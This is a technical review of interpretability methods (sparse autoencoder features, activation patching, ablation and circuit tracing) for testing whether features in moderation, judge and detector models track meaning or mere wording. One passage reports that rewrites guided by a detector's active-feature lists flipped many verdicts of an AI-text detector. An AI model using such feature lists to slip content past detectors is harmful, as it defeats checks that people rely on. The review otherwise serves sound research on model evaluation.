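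The search for counterexamples shows that failures exist, but not how common they are. Ten rounds produce up to 50 paraphrases, so even a feature that missed a random 5% of them would have a 46% chance of producing the three false negatives the search required. But most of the searches with a reported length were much shorter. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 of the 248 features, and 115 of those needed only one or two. That means at least three failures among no more than ten texts of each kind, which would happen only about 1% of the time with a 5% failure rate. So these features failed often on texts that Gemini wrote to make them fail, but how often they fail on ordinary text is unknown.

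Would any feature have passed? Ma and colleagues report no positive control, meaning a feature already known to track meaning that they put through the same procedure. Without one, a score of zero out of 248 could mean that none of the features is semantic or that the test is too hard. The closest thing to a positive control comes from Wang and colleagues, whose Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words. But a feature that misses a third of the rewrites would miss about three in every ten, which might well be enough to fail the test that Ma and colleagues used. (The two studies define a miss differently, so this is only a guess.)

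Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features selected by contrast, and they leave open that a feature might respond to a mixture of cue words and reasoning. Information about reasoning might also be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone, or the model might represent it nonlinearly. The same could be true of threats. One feature might cover threats of violence, another blackmail and a third politely worded threats. Each would fail as a general threat feature, even if together they covered nearly all threats.

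In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing features linked to reasoning also removed nearly all the boxed final answers and much of the mathematical formatting. The paper concludes that the same features encode both reasoning and formatting. That conclusion may be too strong, because the output also became repetitive, and a generally impaired model could stop formatting its answers whatever the features represent.

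### Better controls

The simplest improvement is to also insert random words at the same positions, matched to the trigger words in frequency and token count. If three trigger words give a d of 0.7 and three random words give 0.3, only about 0.4 is due to the particular words, and the rest is due to the disruption. Ma and colleagues report no such control. Another option is to insert the trigger words of a different candidate feature, which also come from reasoning texts and so match in subject and style. If the feature for "First, I need to" also reacted to "denominator", it would have to be detecting something broader than its own phrase.

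A second control uses the trigger word in another sense, inside a normal sentence. Wang and colleagues give the example "Please wait by the entrance", which contains "wait" but no change of plan. Similarly, "This workout will kill me" contains "kill" but no threat. Minegishi and colleagues found that attention, which brings in information from the surrounding words, helps models distinguish a word's senses. When "kill" is inserted at the start of a recipe, no context indicates its sense, so a feature that normally uses context might be active by default. In the workout sentence, the context rules out a threat, so a semantic feature should stay inactive.

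Inserting trigger words tests whether they are enough to activate the feature, and one can test whether they are also necessary by deleting them from real threats. One can then compare the drop in activity with the drop from deleting random words. The text must still be a threat after the deletion, so "I will kill you and burn your house down" is a better starting point than "I will kill you tonight".

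The search for counterexamples would benefit most from a positive control and a failure rate. The control could be a probe trained to recognise threats in many wordings, or one of the features that Karne found stayed active through translation and paraphrase. If the control also failed, the thresholds would be too strict. To estimate the failure rate, one could let the model search for a pattern, then fix that pattern and test it on 100 new texts chosen without regard to the feature's activity. If the feature handled all 100 correctly, its true failure rate on such texts would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

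### Whether single-token features are causally needed

The most extreme lexical features respond to a single word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for such features and tested what happens when they remove one.

They looked at the 20 tokens with a feature's highest activations and set three requirements. At least 60% of the tokens had to be the same word, ignoring capitals. The word had to be complete, not a piece of one. And the gap between the highest activation v₁ and the second highest v₂ had to be large:

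(v₁ − v₂) / v₁ ≥ 0.3

In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, 91% of them in the first layer. The paper reports this as 1.48%, but that figure divides the total from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The 364 features are 0.12% of all 294,912. The paper's percentages were lower for two Gemma 2 models and close to zero for two models with LlamaScope SAEs, a public set for Llama-type models.

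Lexical features may be more common than the GPT-2 count of 364 suggests. Without the whole-word requirement, the count rises to 4,227. The gap requirement is also odd, because it would exclude a feature that activated equally strongly every time "kill" appeared, since its two highest activations would be the same. A feature can also be lexical without being tied to one token, such as a feature for "First, I need to".

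For the ablation, Cho and colleagues instead chose features whose direction points toward one token's vector much more than toward any other. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they removed other features with similar activity. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer. Removals in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while removals in late layers changed the output directly.

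This result partly follows from the method, since subtracting a direction that points toward a token's vector can lower that token's logit almost automatically. To check for this, Cho and colleagues used control directions that were similarly aligned with a token, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine combinations they tried. So the model does seem to use these features.

The effects are usually small, though. Features for ordinary nouns, which made up 52% of the total, lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, which cuts the word's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522. These figures also measure how likely the model is to write the word next, whereas a moderation model that reads "kill" has to answer "yes" or "no". A feature could affect the model's chance of writing "kill" without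 affecting its moderation answer, or the reverse.

The effect of removing a feature also depends on the SAE. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the token's rank stayed within about twice its original value in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features compensated. With GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, the share was 62% to 71%. The models differed too, so this comparison can't show whether the SAEs caused the gap. But when Cho and colleagues compared token-matched features from two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK features had larger effects than removing the GemmaScope ones. A researcher who switches SAEs therefore has to repeat the ablation, even for a feature that only detects "kill".

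## Testing whether a feature carries the verdict

Suppose a moderation model gives "I will kill you tonight" log-odds of 2.0 in favor of "threat", but gives the rewrite "You won't live to see tomorrow" only 0.8. A feature inside the model is less active on the rewrite. Its weaker activation may have lowered the log-odds, but the rewrite changed many other features too. To learn how much this feature contributed, a researcher has to change only that feature.

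### Copying one feature between two texts

The test is activation patching applied to a single feature: the researcher runs the rewrite again, but gives the feature the value it had on the original. If the values are *f*ₒ on the original and *f*ᵣ on the rewrite, and *d* is the feature's direction, the edited activation is:

x′ = x + (fₒ − fᵣ) · d

With values of 4.0 and 1.0, this adds three times the feature's direction. Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including the reconstruction error. Suppose the log-odds are now 1.4. The share of the gap recovered is:

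share = (patched − rewrite) / (original − rewrite) = (1.4 − 0.8) / (2.0 − 0.8) = 0.5

Restoring this one feature reverses half of the drop in the verdict, a share of 0.5. A share of 0 would mean that restoring the feature has no effect, and a share of 1 would mean that it fully restores the original verdict.

These two messages don't line up word by word, so the edit is safest at a token that follows the message in both prompts, such as the last token before the answer. Testing a feature that is active only at the word "kill" requires a pair of messages that differ by only one word.

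Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used this measure in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* on pairs like "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". Their "verdict" was the model's preference for singular or plural verbs. They combined 367 verb pairs because a feature that favors "is" over "are" might reflect something other than number. A study of threats could also check its result with more than one pair of answer words.

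The effect depended heavily on the direction of copying. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, copying the strongest plural feature's value from the singular sentence into the plural one closed 64% of the gap, while copying it the other way closed only 21%. A researcher who tried only the second direction would have thought the feature much less important.

Shares for separate features don't have to add up to 1, so a share of 0.5 for one feature doesn't mean that all the others account for exactly 0.5. For the eight plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov list for these sentences, the shares add up to 3.60 in the first direction and 0.79 in the second. One possible explanation is that the model's judgment depends on several plural features being present together, so removing any one has a large effect while adding one has little.

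The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. Suppose one pair has a gap of 1.2 and patching recovers 0.6, while another has a gap of 0.1 and patching recovers 0.2. The shares are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25. Dividing the total recovered by the total gap gives 0.8 / 1.3, or 0.62, which is a much better summary. Setting a minimum gap in advance also helps.

Copying a value the feature actually had is safer than setting the feature to some large number. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they forced it on at the end of a sentence. In normal use, its activity there followed the noun inside the relative clause rather than the main subject, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

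### What each outcome allows one to conclude

Before any patching, there are four possible results:

| Feature | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The feature may be responsible, and patching can estimate for how much |
| Changes | Stays the same | The verdict doesn't depend on this change, or something else offset it |
| Stays the same | Changes | The cause of the change lies elsewhere |
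| Stays the same | Stays the same | The feature may support the verdict or be irrelevant to it |

When the feature changes and the verdict doesn't, the share is undefined because there is no gap to recover. Patching is still worthwhile, but the result is then the change in log-odds. If both texts have log-odds of 2.0 and restoring the feature raises the rewrite's to 2.6, the feature does affect the verdict, and another difference between the texts had offset its loss.

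A feature that stays the same can't explain a change in the verdict by itself, but the verdict may still depend on it. For example, a feature for killing might be equally active on "I will kill you" and "I will never kill you". The negation explains the difference between the verdicts, but without the killing feature the model might not call the first message a threat.

If neither changes, ablating the feature on both texts can help show whether it supports the verdict. If the log-odds fall by a similar amount on each, the verdict depends on the feature under both wordings. If they don't fall, the feature may still matter, because other features may be compensating, as Cho and colleagues' results with LlamaScope suggested.

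### Ablating a feature and rewriting it away

A researcher can also try to remove a feature by editing the text so that nothing in it activates the feature. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such edits with ablation. Their detectors classify documents as written by an AI or not. A detector runs a document through Gemma 2 2B and records each SAE feature's highest value. A logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of these values to get the log-odds of "AI", here called the AI score.

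To ablate a feature, Dugan and colleagues set its value to zero. For the rewrite, they gave a language model the feature's description and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They did this for up to 50 features per document, in 1,000 peer reviews and 1,000 general texts.

On peer reviews, ablation and rewriting moved the score in the same direction for 89% to 99% of features, depending on the detector. On general texts, the figure was only 60% to 81%, where chance would give about 50%. These four features show what can happen:

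| Feature | Texts | Drop in AI score, ablation | Drop in AI score, rewrite | Shift in this feature | Average shift in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods and apostrophes | General | 0.374 | −0.122 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Punctuation that ends a sentence | General | −0.047 | 0.104 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Forms of "to be" | Peer reviews | −0.028 | −0.538 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| The word "paper" | Peer reviews | −0.219 | −0.229 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

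A negative drop means a rise. The last two columns are in units of a feature's typical activity, so removing the feature completely would produce a shift of about 1.

For the periods and apostrophes feature, ablation lowered the AI score, but the rewrite raised it by 0.122. The rewrite shifted the feature by only 1%, unsurprisingly, since it is hard to write normal English without periods. The other active features, roughly 100 per document, shifted on average by 22% of their typical activity, which adds up to a far larger change. The rise in the score therefore provides almost no evidence about the punctuation feature.

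This wasn't the only such case. For 6 of the 18 features the paper lists as most often targeted in general texts (six for each of three detectors), the other features shifted more on average than the target did. This didn't happen for any of the 18 listed for peer reviews, where many targets were specific words that a paraphraser can easily replace. Replacing the word "paper", for example, removed that feature almost perfectly, and the two methods gave nearly the same result.

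But a larger shift in the target feature isn't enough to make a rewrite a clean test. The rewrites removed much of the sentence-ending punctuation feature, yet rewriting and ablation still had effects in opposite directions. For forms of "to be", the effects were in the same direction, but the rewrite's was 19 times as large, so most of it must have come from other features. Checking only whether the signs match would count this as a success.

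Because the detector is linear, a rewrite changes the log-odds by the sum of *w* · Δf over all features, where *w* is a feature's weight and Δf is the change in its value. Ablation isolates one term of this sum. Dugan and colleagues expected the rewrite and the ablation to have equal effects if their descriptions were faithful, but that would require the rewrite to remove the target feature completely and leave every other feature unchanged. With a linear detector, one can calculate the target's term and report it next to the total. In a language model, later layers combine features in complicated ways, so measuring the target's contribution requires patching.

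Rewrites do show what happens to the verdict when someone edits the text. In a separate experiment, Dugan and colleagues had a model rewrite AI-written documents to look human. A plain request changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. On peer reviews, three rounds of rewriting guided by lists of the detector's active features changed between 20% and 97%. The lists were evidently useful to an attacker, even though a rewrite aimed at one feature often changes many.

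The ablations show exactly what a feature contributes to the logistic regression, because the contribution is simple arithmetic, but they don't show whether the feature would affect a verdict that Gemma produced itself.

### A profession classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example of correcting a classifier by ablating features. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn to tell the groups apart by either profession or gender. They then tested it on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

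| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating gender features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. To correct this, Marks and colleagues found the features with the largest effect on its output, and a person inspected each one and picked out those related to gender rather than profession. Ablating these features removed most of the bias. After more training on the same biased data, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The procedure needed no examples of male nurses or female professors, so it is attractive when such examples are hard to get.

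The correction method is called SHIFT. A later post, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that 10 of the 55 ablated gender features came from the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token and hasn't yet combined it with its context. Ablating just those 10 raised accuracy to 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% overall but only 58.5% in the worst group.

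The post's next experiment used no SAEs and instead deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training texts. A new classifier reached 93.7% when it read an earlier layer and 86.5% when it read the layer used in the original experiment. So the gender cue was largely lexical, and here lexical features did carry the verdict. The post concludes only that this dataset is too easy to show the method's value, not that the method is bad. I find that hard to dispute, since a search for "he" and "she" would have worked about as well.

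Later studies changed the model or the way of choosing features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test on three models and got similar results with fewer features and less computation, though on the same easy dataset. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) found that ablating features in Gemma-2-9B chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model still recognised names accurately. For bias about education, features chosen by correlation worked better.

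Estimated effects need checking because they can be too small. Patching thousands of features one by one is slow, so Marks and colleagues used a shortcut that multiplies the change in a feature by the slope of the output at the feature's current value. If the slope is 0.1 log-odds per unit, the estimated increase from adding 3.0 to the feature is 0.3, but the true increase in the worked case above was 0.6. Marks and colleagues found the shortcut accurate in most of the model, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. In the same model, a slope-based search by Solinsky and Pakhomov missed two first-layer plural features that had strong effects when patched in full. The shortcut is therefore least reliable in the early layers, where features for single words are most common.

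### Controls for an intervention

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will move the verdict, so a feature's effect means little without a comparison. Random features are the usual control, but most of them are inactive on a given text, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Even among active features, the more active ones tend to have larger effects. In 303 ablations described in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), the rank correlation between a feature's activity and the disturbance from removing it was 0.896. Removing a strongly active feature would therefore usually have a larger effect than removing a weakly active control, whatever either represents.

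The control features should come from the same layer as the tested feature and be about as active on the same text. Liu and Deng paired each feature with another that was active on the same prompt and had a direction vector within 5% of the same length. For groups of features, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares three runs: one with the SAE in place but unmodified, one with the chosen features set to zero, and one with an equal number of random features set to zero. It also requires a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. By the same logic, ablating a threat feature should lower the log-odds on threats more than it changes them on complaints about a workout.

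Six strong features move the activation further than six weak ones, so a control with the same number of features can still produce a change of a different size. A further control is to measure the length of the total change and add a random vector of the same length. If the patch in the worked case recovers 0.5 of the gap and 20 matched controls recover between −0.1 and 0.1, the effect is probably specific to the feature. If the controls recover 0.4 on average, most of the effect is not specific to it.

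The SAE's reconstruction error also needs a control. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs that left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the researchers treated each error term as a component with its own effect.

An SAE can reconstruct both texts in a minimal pair fairly well and still lose nearly everything that distinguishes them, because the texts are so similar. Liga and colleagues checked how well 14 SAEs captured the difference between the two versions of a pair. The median R² was 0.04, and the best was 0.38. If every feature has a low share, the cause of the verdict change might therefore be in the error term. To find out, one can copy the error term from the original into the rewrite and measure how much of the gap that recovers.

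Effects can also cancel. Suppose a rewrite weakens a threat feature, which lowers the log-odds of the verdict by 0.6, and strengthens a hostile-tone feature, which raises them by 0.5. Copying both features' values from the original changes the log-odds by only about 0.1, so a researcher who tested them only as a group might dismiss both. Testing each feature separately and then together would reveal the two effects. A single feature's effects can also cancel in an average over pairs, if it raises the log-odds in half the pairs and lowers them in the rest, so reporting the average absolute effect alongside the signed average is useful.

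### Moral, legal and preference judgments

Because their SAEs captured so little of the difference within pairs, Liga and colleagues based their causal claims on attention heads. In 14 models, they copied each head's output between versions such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", then picked the ten heads per model that seemed most specific to moral judgments. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a separate benchmark, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

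The heads carry part of the moral verdict, but they aren't specific to morality. They accounted for the same share of the total effect when the phrases differed in manners, prudence or another non-moral standard (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without those comparison pairs, the heads could easily have been mistaken for specifically moral ones.

The SAE features did worse. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, 91 supposedly moral features clearly responded more to the word "morally" than to the moral content of the prompt. Their average activity was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced that word. On neutral prompts, replacing "typically" with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

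*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to shift its answers. It compares a direction for a whole moral concept with the combined directions of a few selected SAE features. Steering can show that a direction can change a moral judgment but, as with the plural feature that followed the wrong noun, it can't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

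*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) looked for 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as whether a company took security measures. For each pattern, a single SAE feature separated passages with and without it well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00 at the best layer. But a classifier that saw only words and word pairs was nearly perfect too, so the features could be tracking either the wording or the legal facts. The study did not test causation by changing the features, so it is also unknown whether they affect a model's legal conclusions.

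Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, intervened on 41 models that choose the better of two answers. Many such judges favor an answer because of its position. Removing the attention heads most responsible reduced this bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction for answer length eliminated the preference for longer answers, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before.

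Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that a judge can contain the right information and still give the wrong verdict. On a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A simple probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface cues. A feature that tracks quality could therefore pass every paraphrase test yet have little influence on the verdict. They distinguish between information a probe can read, information that can change the verdict when edited, and information the judge actually used, and they claim to have shown only the first two.

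The researchers used a check with random heads to catch an error in their own analysis of reward models, which score answers instead of choosing between them. A common method estimates each component's effect from its direct contribution to the output. These estimates had seemed to match the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97, but the check showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

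## Tracing circuits across different wordings

Patching can show how much one feature contributes to a verdict, but a verdict usually depends on many features, attention heads and MLPs. The important parts and the connections between them form a circuit. A model might recognise both "I will kill you tonight" and "You won't live to see tomorrow" as threats through the same circuit, or it might use a separate circuit for the word "kill". To find out, researchers trace the circuit for each wording and measure how much the circuits overlap.

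### Comparing circuits whose tokens don't line up

A node in an attribution graph is usually a feature at a particular token position, so a threat feature that is active at the third token of one message and the seventh token of another counts as two different nodes. Two graphs could therefore contain the same features and have no nodes in common.

The usual solution is to ignore token positions and compare only the features, or the heads and MLPs. This loses information about order. "I will kill you, not help you" and "I will help you, not kill you" may activate the same features in a different order, so their circuits could look alike even though the verdicts are opposite. Aligning spans that have the same role in both texts preserves some of the order.

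Feldhus and colleagues measure the Jaccard overlap of two circuits for both components (heads and MLPs) and edges (the connections between components). Edge overlap is stricter, because two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently. Component overlap is easier to get by chance, because a model has far fewer components than possible edges. When they traced the same ten text pairs in Qwen2.5-7B with two versions of their method, the circuits shared 31% of their edges and 55% of their components. The edge overlap is stronger evidence of similarity because it was 125 times a level that random circuits rarely exceed, while the component overlap was 5.9 times the equivalent level for components.

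A third tracing method, which tests edges one at a time, shared 3% of its edges with either of the other two. Overlap between the circuits for two wordings is therefore meaningful only if the same method traced both.

An overlap also needs a ceiling and a floor for comparison. The ceiling is the overlap between circuits traced on two random halves of the texts, with the question worded the same way for both. It shows how much a circuit changes when only the sample differs. The floor is the overlap between random circuits of the same size. Two random sets of 200 edges from a pool of 5,000 share 8 on average, out of 392 distinct edges, which gives an overlap of about 2%. That floor is very easy to beat, so the overlap with a circuit for a different task is a useful additional baseline.

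### Pooling a feature over several phrasings

One can also combine the results from several phrasings instead of comparing two circuits. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides a tool for this. Friedman and Song mainly look for features related to a fact by editing the fact. They change Gemma-2-2B's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, trace the same prompt in the original and edited models, and look for features that appear or disappear.

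Because token positions differ between phrasings, the pooling tool adds up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt. It divides this sum by the prompt's median to get Φ(p), and then takes a power mean over *m* phrasings:

pooled score = [(1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines whether the score rewards breadth or a single strong response. Here are two invented features and three phrasings:

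| Scores on the three phrasings | Pooled with ρ = 1/2 | Pooled with ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 1.3 | 6.9 |

Both features average 4. The feature that responds to every phrasing ranks higher with ρ = 1/2, and the one that responds to a single phrasing ranks higher with ρ = 2. A search for semantic features should therefore use the smaller exponent, while the larger one could help find features tied to one wording.

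The tool also drops any feature that rises on some phrasings and falls on others. This makes the list cleaner but removes some of the features most sensitive to wording, so one can't use the remaining list to estimate how stable features are in general. Friedman and Song released the pooling tool without evaluating it.

They evaluated the single-prompt method on 500 edits. Newly appearing features made up 94.4% of the edited model's graph, far too many to be about the fact, so the method needs a floor. To set one, they measured how much activity changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not have affected. Features whose activity rose by more than the 99th percentile of those changes made up only 14.0% of the graph. Applying the floor also cut the share of vanished features from 27.2% to 3.2%.

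In 24 edits, patching the top 5% of the newly appeared nodes raised the new answer's centred logit (its logit minus the average over all tokens) by 9.98. Patching the same number of nodes chosen by influence alone raised it by 5.90. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well.

A study of rewording could use harmless messages as a baseline. Before concluding that a paraphrase of a threat changed a feature, researchers would check how much the feature changes when they reword harmless messages in the same way.

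### A shared evaluator in judge models

Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuits models use to reach verdicts. They had five models (two Gemma-3, two Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B) rate texts from 1 to 5 in five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is, how consistent a hypothesis is with a premise, how similar two sentences are, how helpful an answer is and how positive a review is.

For each task, they built pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and opposite correct ratings. They scored each edge by multiplying how much the sending component's output differed between the two prompts by how sensitive the expected rating was to changes at the receiving component. This score is another slope-based estimate of the effect of patching. To check the estimates, they ran the model on one prompt of a pair and restored the highest-scoring edges from the other. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model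 and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all the gap in expected rating.

They then traced a second circuit for each task, using a categorical question about the same texts, such as one answered yes or no. They call the part that both circuits share the Latent Evaluator, and the remaining parts Task Formatters, which turn the judgment into the requested kind of answer. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits together contained 17 attention heads, of which 3 were shared, 9 were used only for ratings and 5 only for yes/no answers.

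To test whether the shared part carries the judgment, they copied its activations from a prompt with a high rating into a categorical prompt that the model would normally answer negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. It worked much less reliably in the other models. Of the 24 combinations tested, 6 had flip rates above 90% and 11 had rates below 10%.

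The paper's explanation is that some formatters don't accept the copied pattern, particularly when three or more answers compete. This is plausible, but Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's own activity may instead be specific to the format in those cases. The evidence for a format-independent judgment is therefore good in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker elsewhere.

The evaluator also contributes to tasks other than judging. Setting it to zero reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%. That is a large loss, though removing an equally large random set of components reduced accuracy further, to about 20%.

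### Rewording the instruction

Feldhus and colleagues used three tasks and two models to test whether the same circuits appear when the prompt is worded differently. The first rewrite changed only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The second also renamed the labels in the prompt, so "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Statement A" and "Statement B".

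The paper's best result was for Qwen2.5-7B on the premise and hypothesis task. With the top 200 edges, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the data and less than 5% for random edges. If each circuit had 200 distinct edges, they would share about 171. The paper concludes that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does.

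The full set of results is more mixed. These are the edge overlaps for the top 100 edges, the size for which the paper lists an exact figure for split halves:

| Model and task | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too | Two halves of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 67.6% | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 59.6% | 31.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, premise and hypothesis | 74.0% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
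| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 56.2% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 59.4% | 45.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, premise and hypothesis | 53.6% | 43.1% | 64.8% |

The reworded circuit exceeds the supposed ceiling in two of the six rows and falls 8 to 18 points short of it in the other four.

An overlap can exceed its ceiling because the two halves used to set the ceiling contain different texts, and each has only half as many, so their circuits are noisier. The reworded prompts presumably contain the same texts as the originals, which raises their overlap. Sample size also matters a lot. For reviews in Gemma-3-12B, the overlap between halves was 22.4% with 145 pairs and 46.5% with 500.

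A fairer test would trace one circuit with the original wording on half of the texts and another with the new wording on the other half. If these circuits overlapped as much as two circuits traced on separate halves with the original wording, the rewording would have had no visible effect. The reworded circuits had an advantage and still fell short in four rows, so the instruction's wording probably affects the circuit somewhat.

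Renaming the labels lowered the overlap by another 10 to 28 points. The remaining overlaps are about as low as those between circuits for different tasks, which range from 24% to 49% in the paper. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the question. The original question is how "logically consistent" the hypothesis is, while the rewritten one is to what degree Statement B follows from Statement A. Two statements can be consistent without either following from the other, as with "It is raining" and "I own a cat."

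### Why the evaluator could still depend on words

Both rewrites leave the judged text unchanged, so they test only whether the circuit depends on how someone asks for the verdict. A circuit could pass this test and still react to single words in the text it judges.

The pairs used to find the circuits can't rule out that the circuits follow wording rather than meaning, because the two texts in a pair differ in both. The review pairs, for instance, match a five-star review with a one-star review of the same length. The first probably contains words like "great" and the second words like "terrible", so an edge that carries only those words would get a high score. In the similarity task, sentences with the same meaning also tend to share more words, so a circuit that counted shared words would do well. Equal token counts solve the alignment problem but don't separate wording from meaning.

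High overlap between the circuits for different tasks doesn't show whether a model's judgment follows wording or meaning. The same components appear in circuits for grammar, sentiment and helpfulness, and they are unlikely to be simple word detectors, since a detector for "terrible" would be no use for judging grammar. But these shared components lie in the middle and late layers, where they may just collect evidence from earlier layers. If the earlier layers pass on only that a review contains the word "terrible", the shared components could turn that into a low rating in the same way as they would a representation of the complaint's meaning.

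Feldhus and colleagues also looked at transcoder features in the circuit's MLPs, which show another way for a feature to seem semantic. In the grammar task, most of the top features near the answer were active on every prompt and signalled that a number was coming next. One in layer 47 responds to the digits 1 to 3 in ordinary text and was more active for ungrammatical sentences. It seems to track the rating the model is about to give. Such a feature would stay active under any paraphrase that leaves the verdict unchanged, even if the model based the verdict on a single word.

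Testing the evaluator would require pairs that separate wording from meaning, as in the four-cell design. The two messages about killing and helping are one such pair, because they contain the same words but have opposite verdicts. If a circuit traced on many such pairs overlapped strongly with the circuit from ordinary pairs, the evaluator would have to depend on more than which words are present.

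### Probe prompts and the roles of features

An attribution graph for one prompt often can't show what its features respond to. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) therefore checks how each feature responds to a few extra prompts. The paper starts from a factual prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traces its graph in Gemma-2-2B. A language model then writes four or five probe prompts about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

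One feature in layer 20 peaked at "is" in the original prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. On the probes, it was also active at "the" and "as", and it was most active just before the word "capital". It evidently helps the model write "capital", and in the original prompt "is" happened to be the word just before where the model would write it.

Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles based on these patterns. A dictionary feature is lexical because it peaks on a single token. One such feature responds to "iPhone" and almost nothing else. A concept feature covers several related words. One was active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*. The third role is for features with diffuse activity across a prompt, and the fourth is for those that promote a particular next word. Features with the same role and name then form a group.

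To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one entity and amplified those for another. In 2,450 swaps among 50 American cities, this changed the model's answer to the other state's capital 72.8% of the time. Swapping random features from the same layers did so 0.7% of the time, and swapping features chosen for their influence did so 4.2% of the time.

The 72.8% success rate depends on choosing the best of seven combinations of groups for each swap and then searching for the right strength. With all three kinds of group (city, state and capital) at a fixed strength, the rate was 31.5%. The strength was also searched for the controls, so the groups clearly contain relevant features, but the higher rate is what is possible after tuning. Success also varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters.

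The 50 city prompts have the same wording except for the name of the city. They form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the overlap between the two graphs in a pair measures how much stays the same when the entity and the answer change. This doesn't test stability under rewording, because graphs that overlap little across cities could still hardly change under paraphrase.

The probes vary the phrasing somewhat, but the instructions ask for the same sentence structure with different content. That is closer to a token swap than to a paraphrase. The published procedure also discards features whose role or name is consistent on less than 60% of the probes, so a stability score calculated afterwards would be too high for features in general. (Friedman and Song, who adapted the method, report that this filter is missing from the code that produced the published tables.)

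For a moderation model, the probes could be paraphrases of the message and harmless messages with "kill", with the question held fixed.

### A shared core that is partly lexical

Most attribution graphs explain why a model chose its next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trace graphs for internal concepts. They train linear probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then trace which features raise a probe's score on a given prompt.

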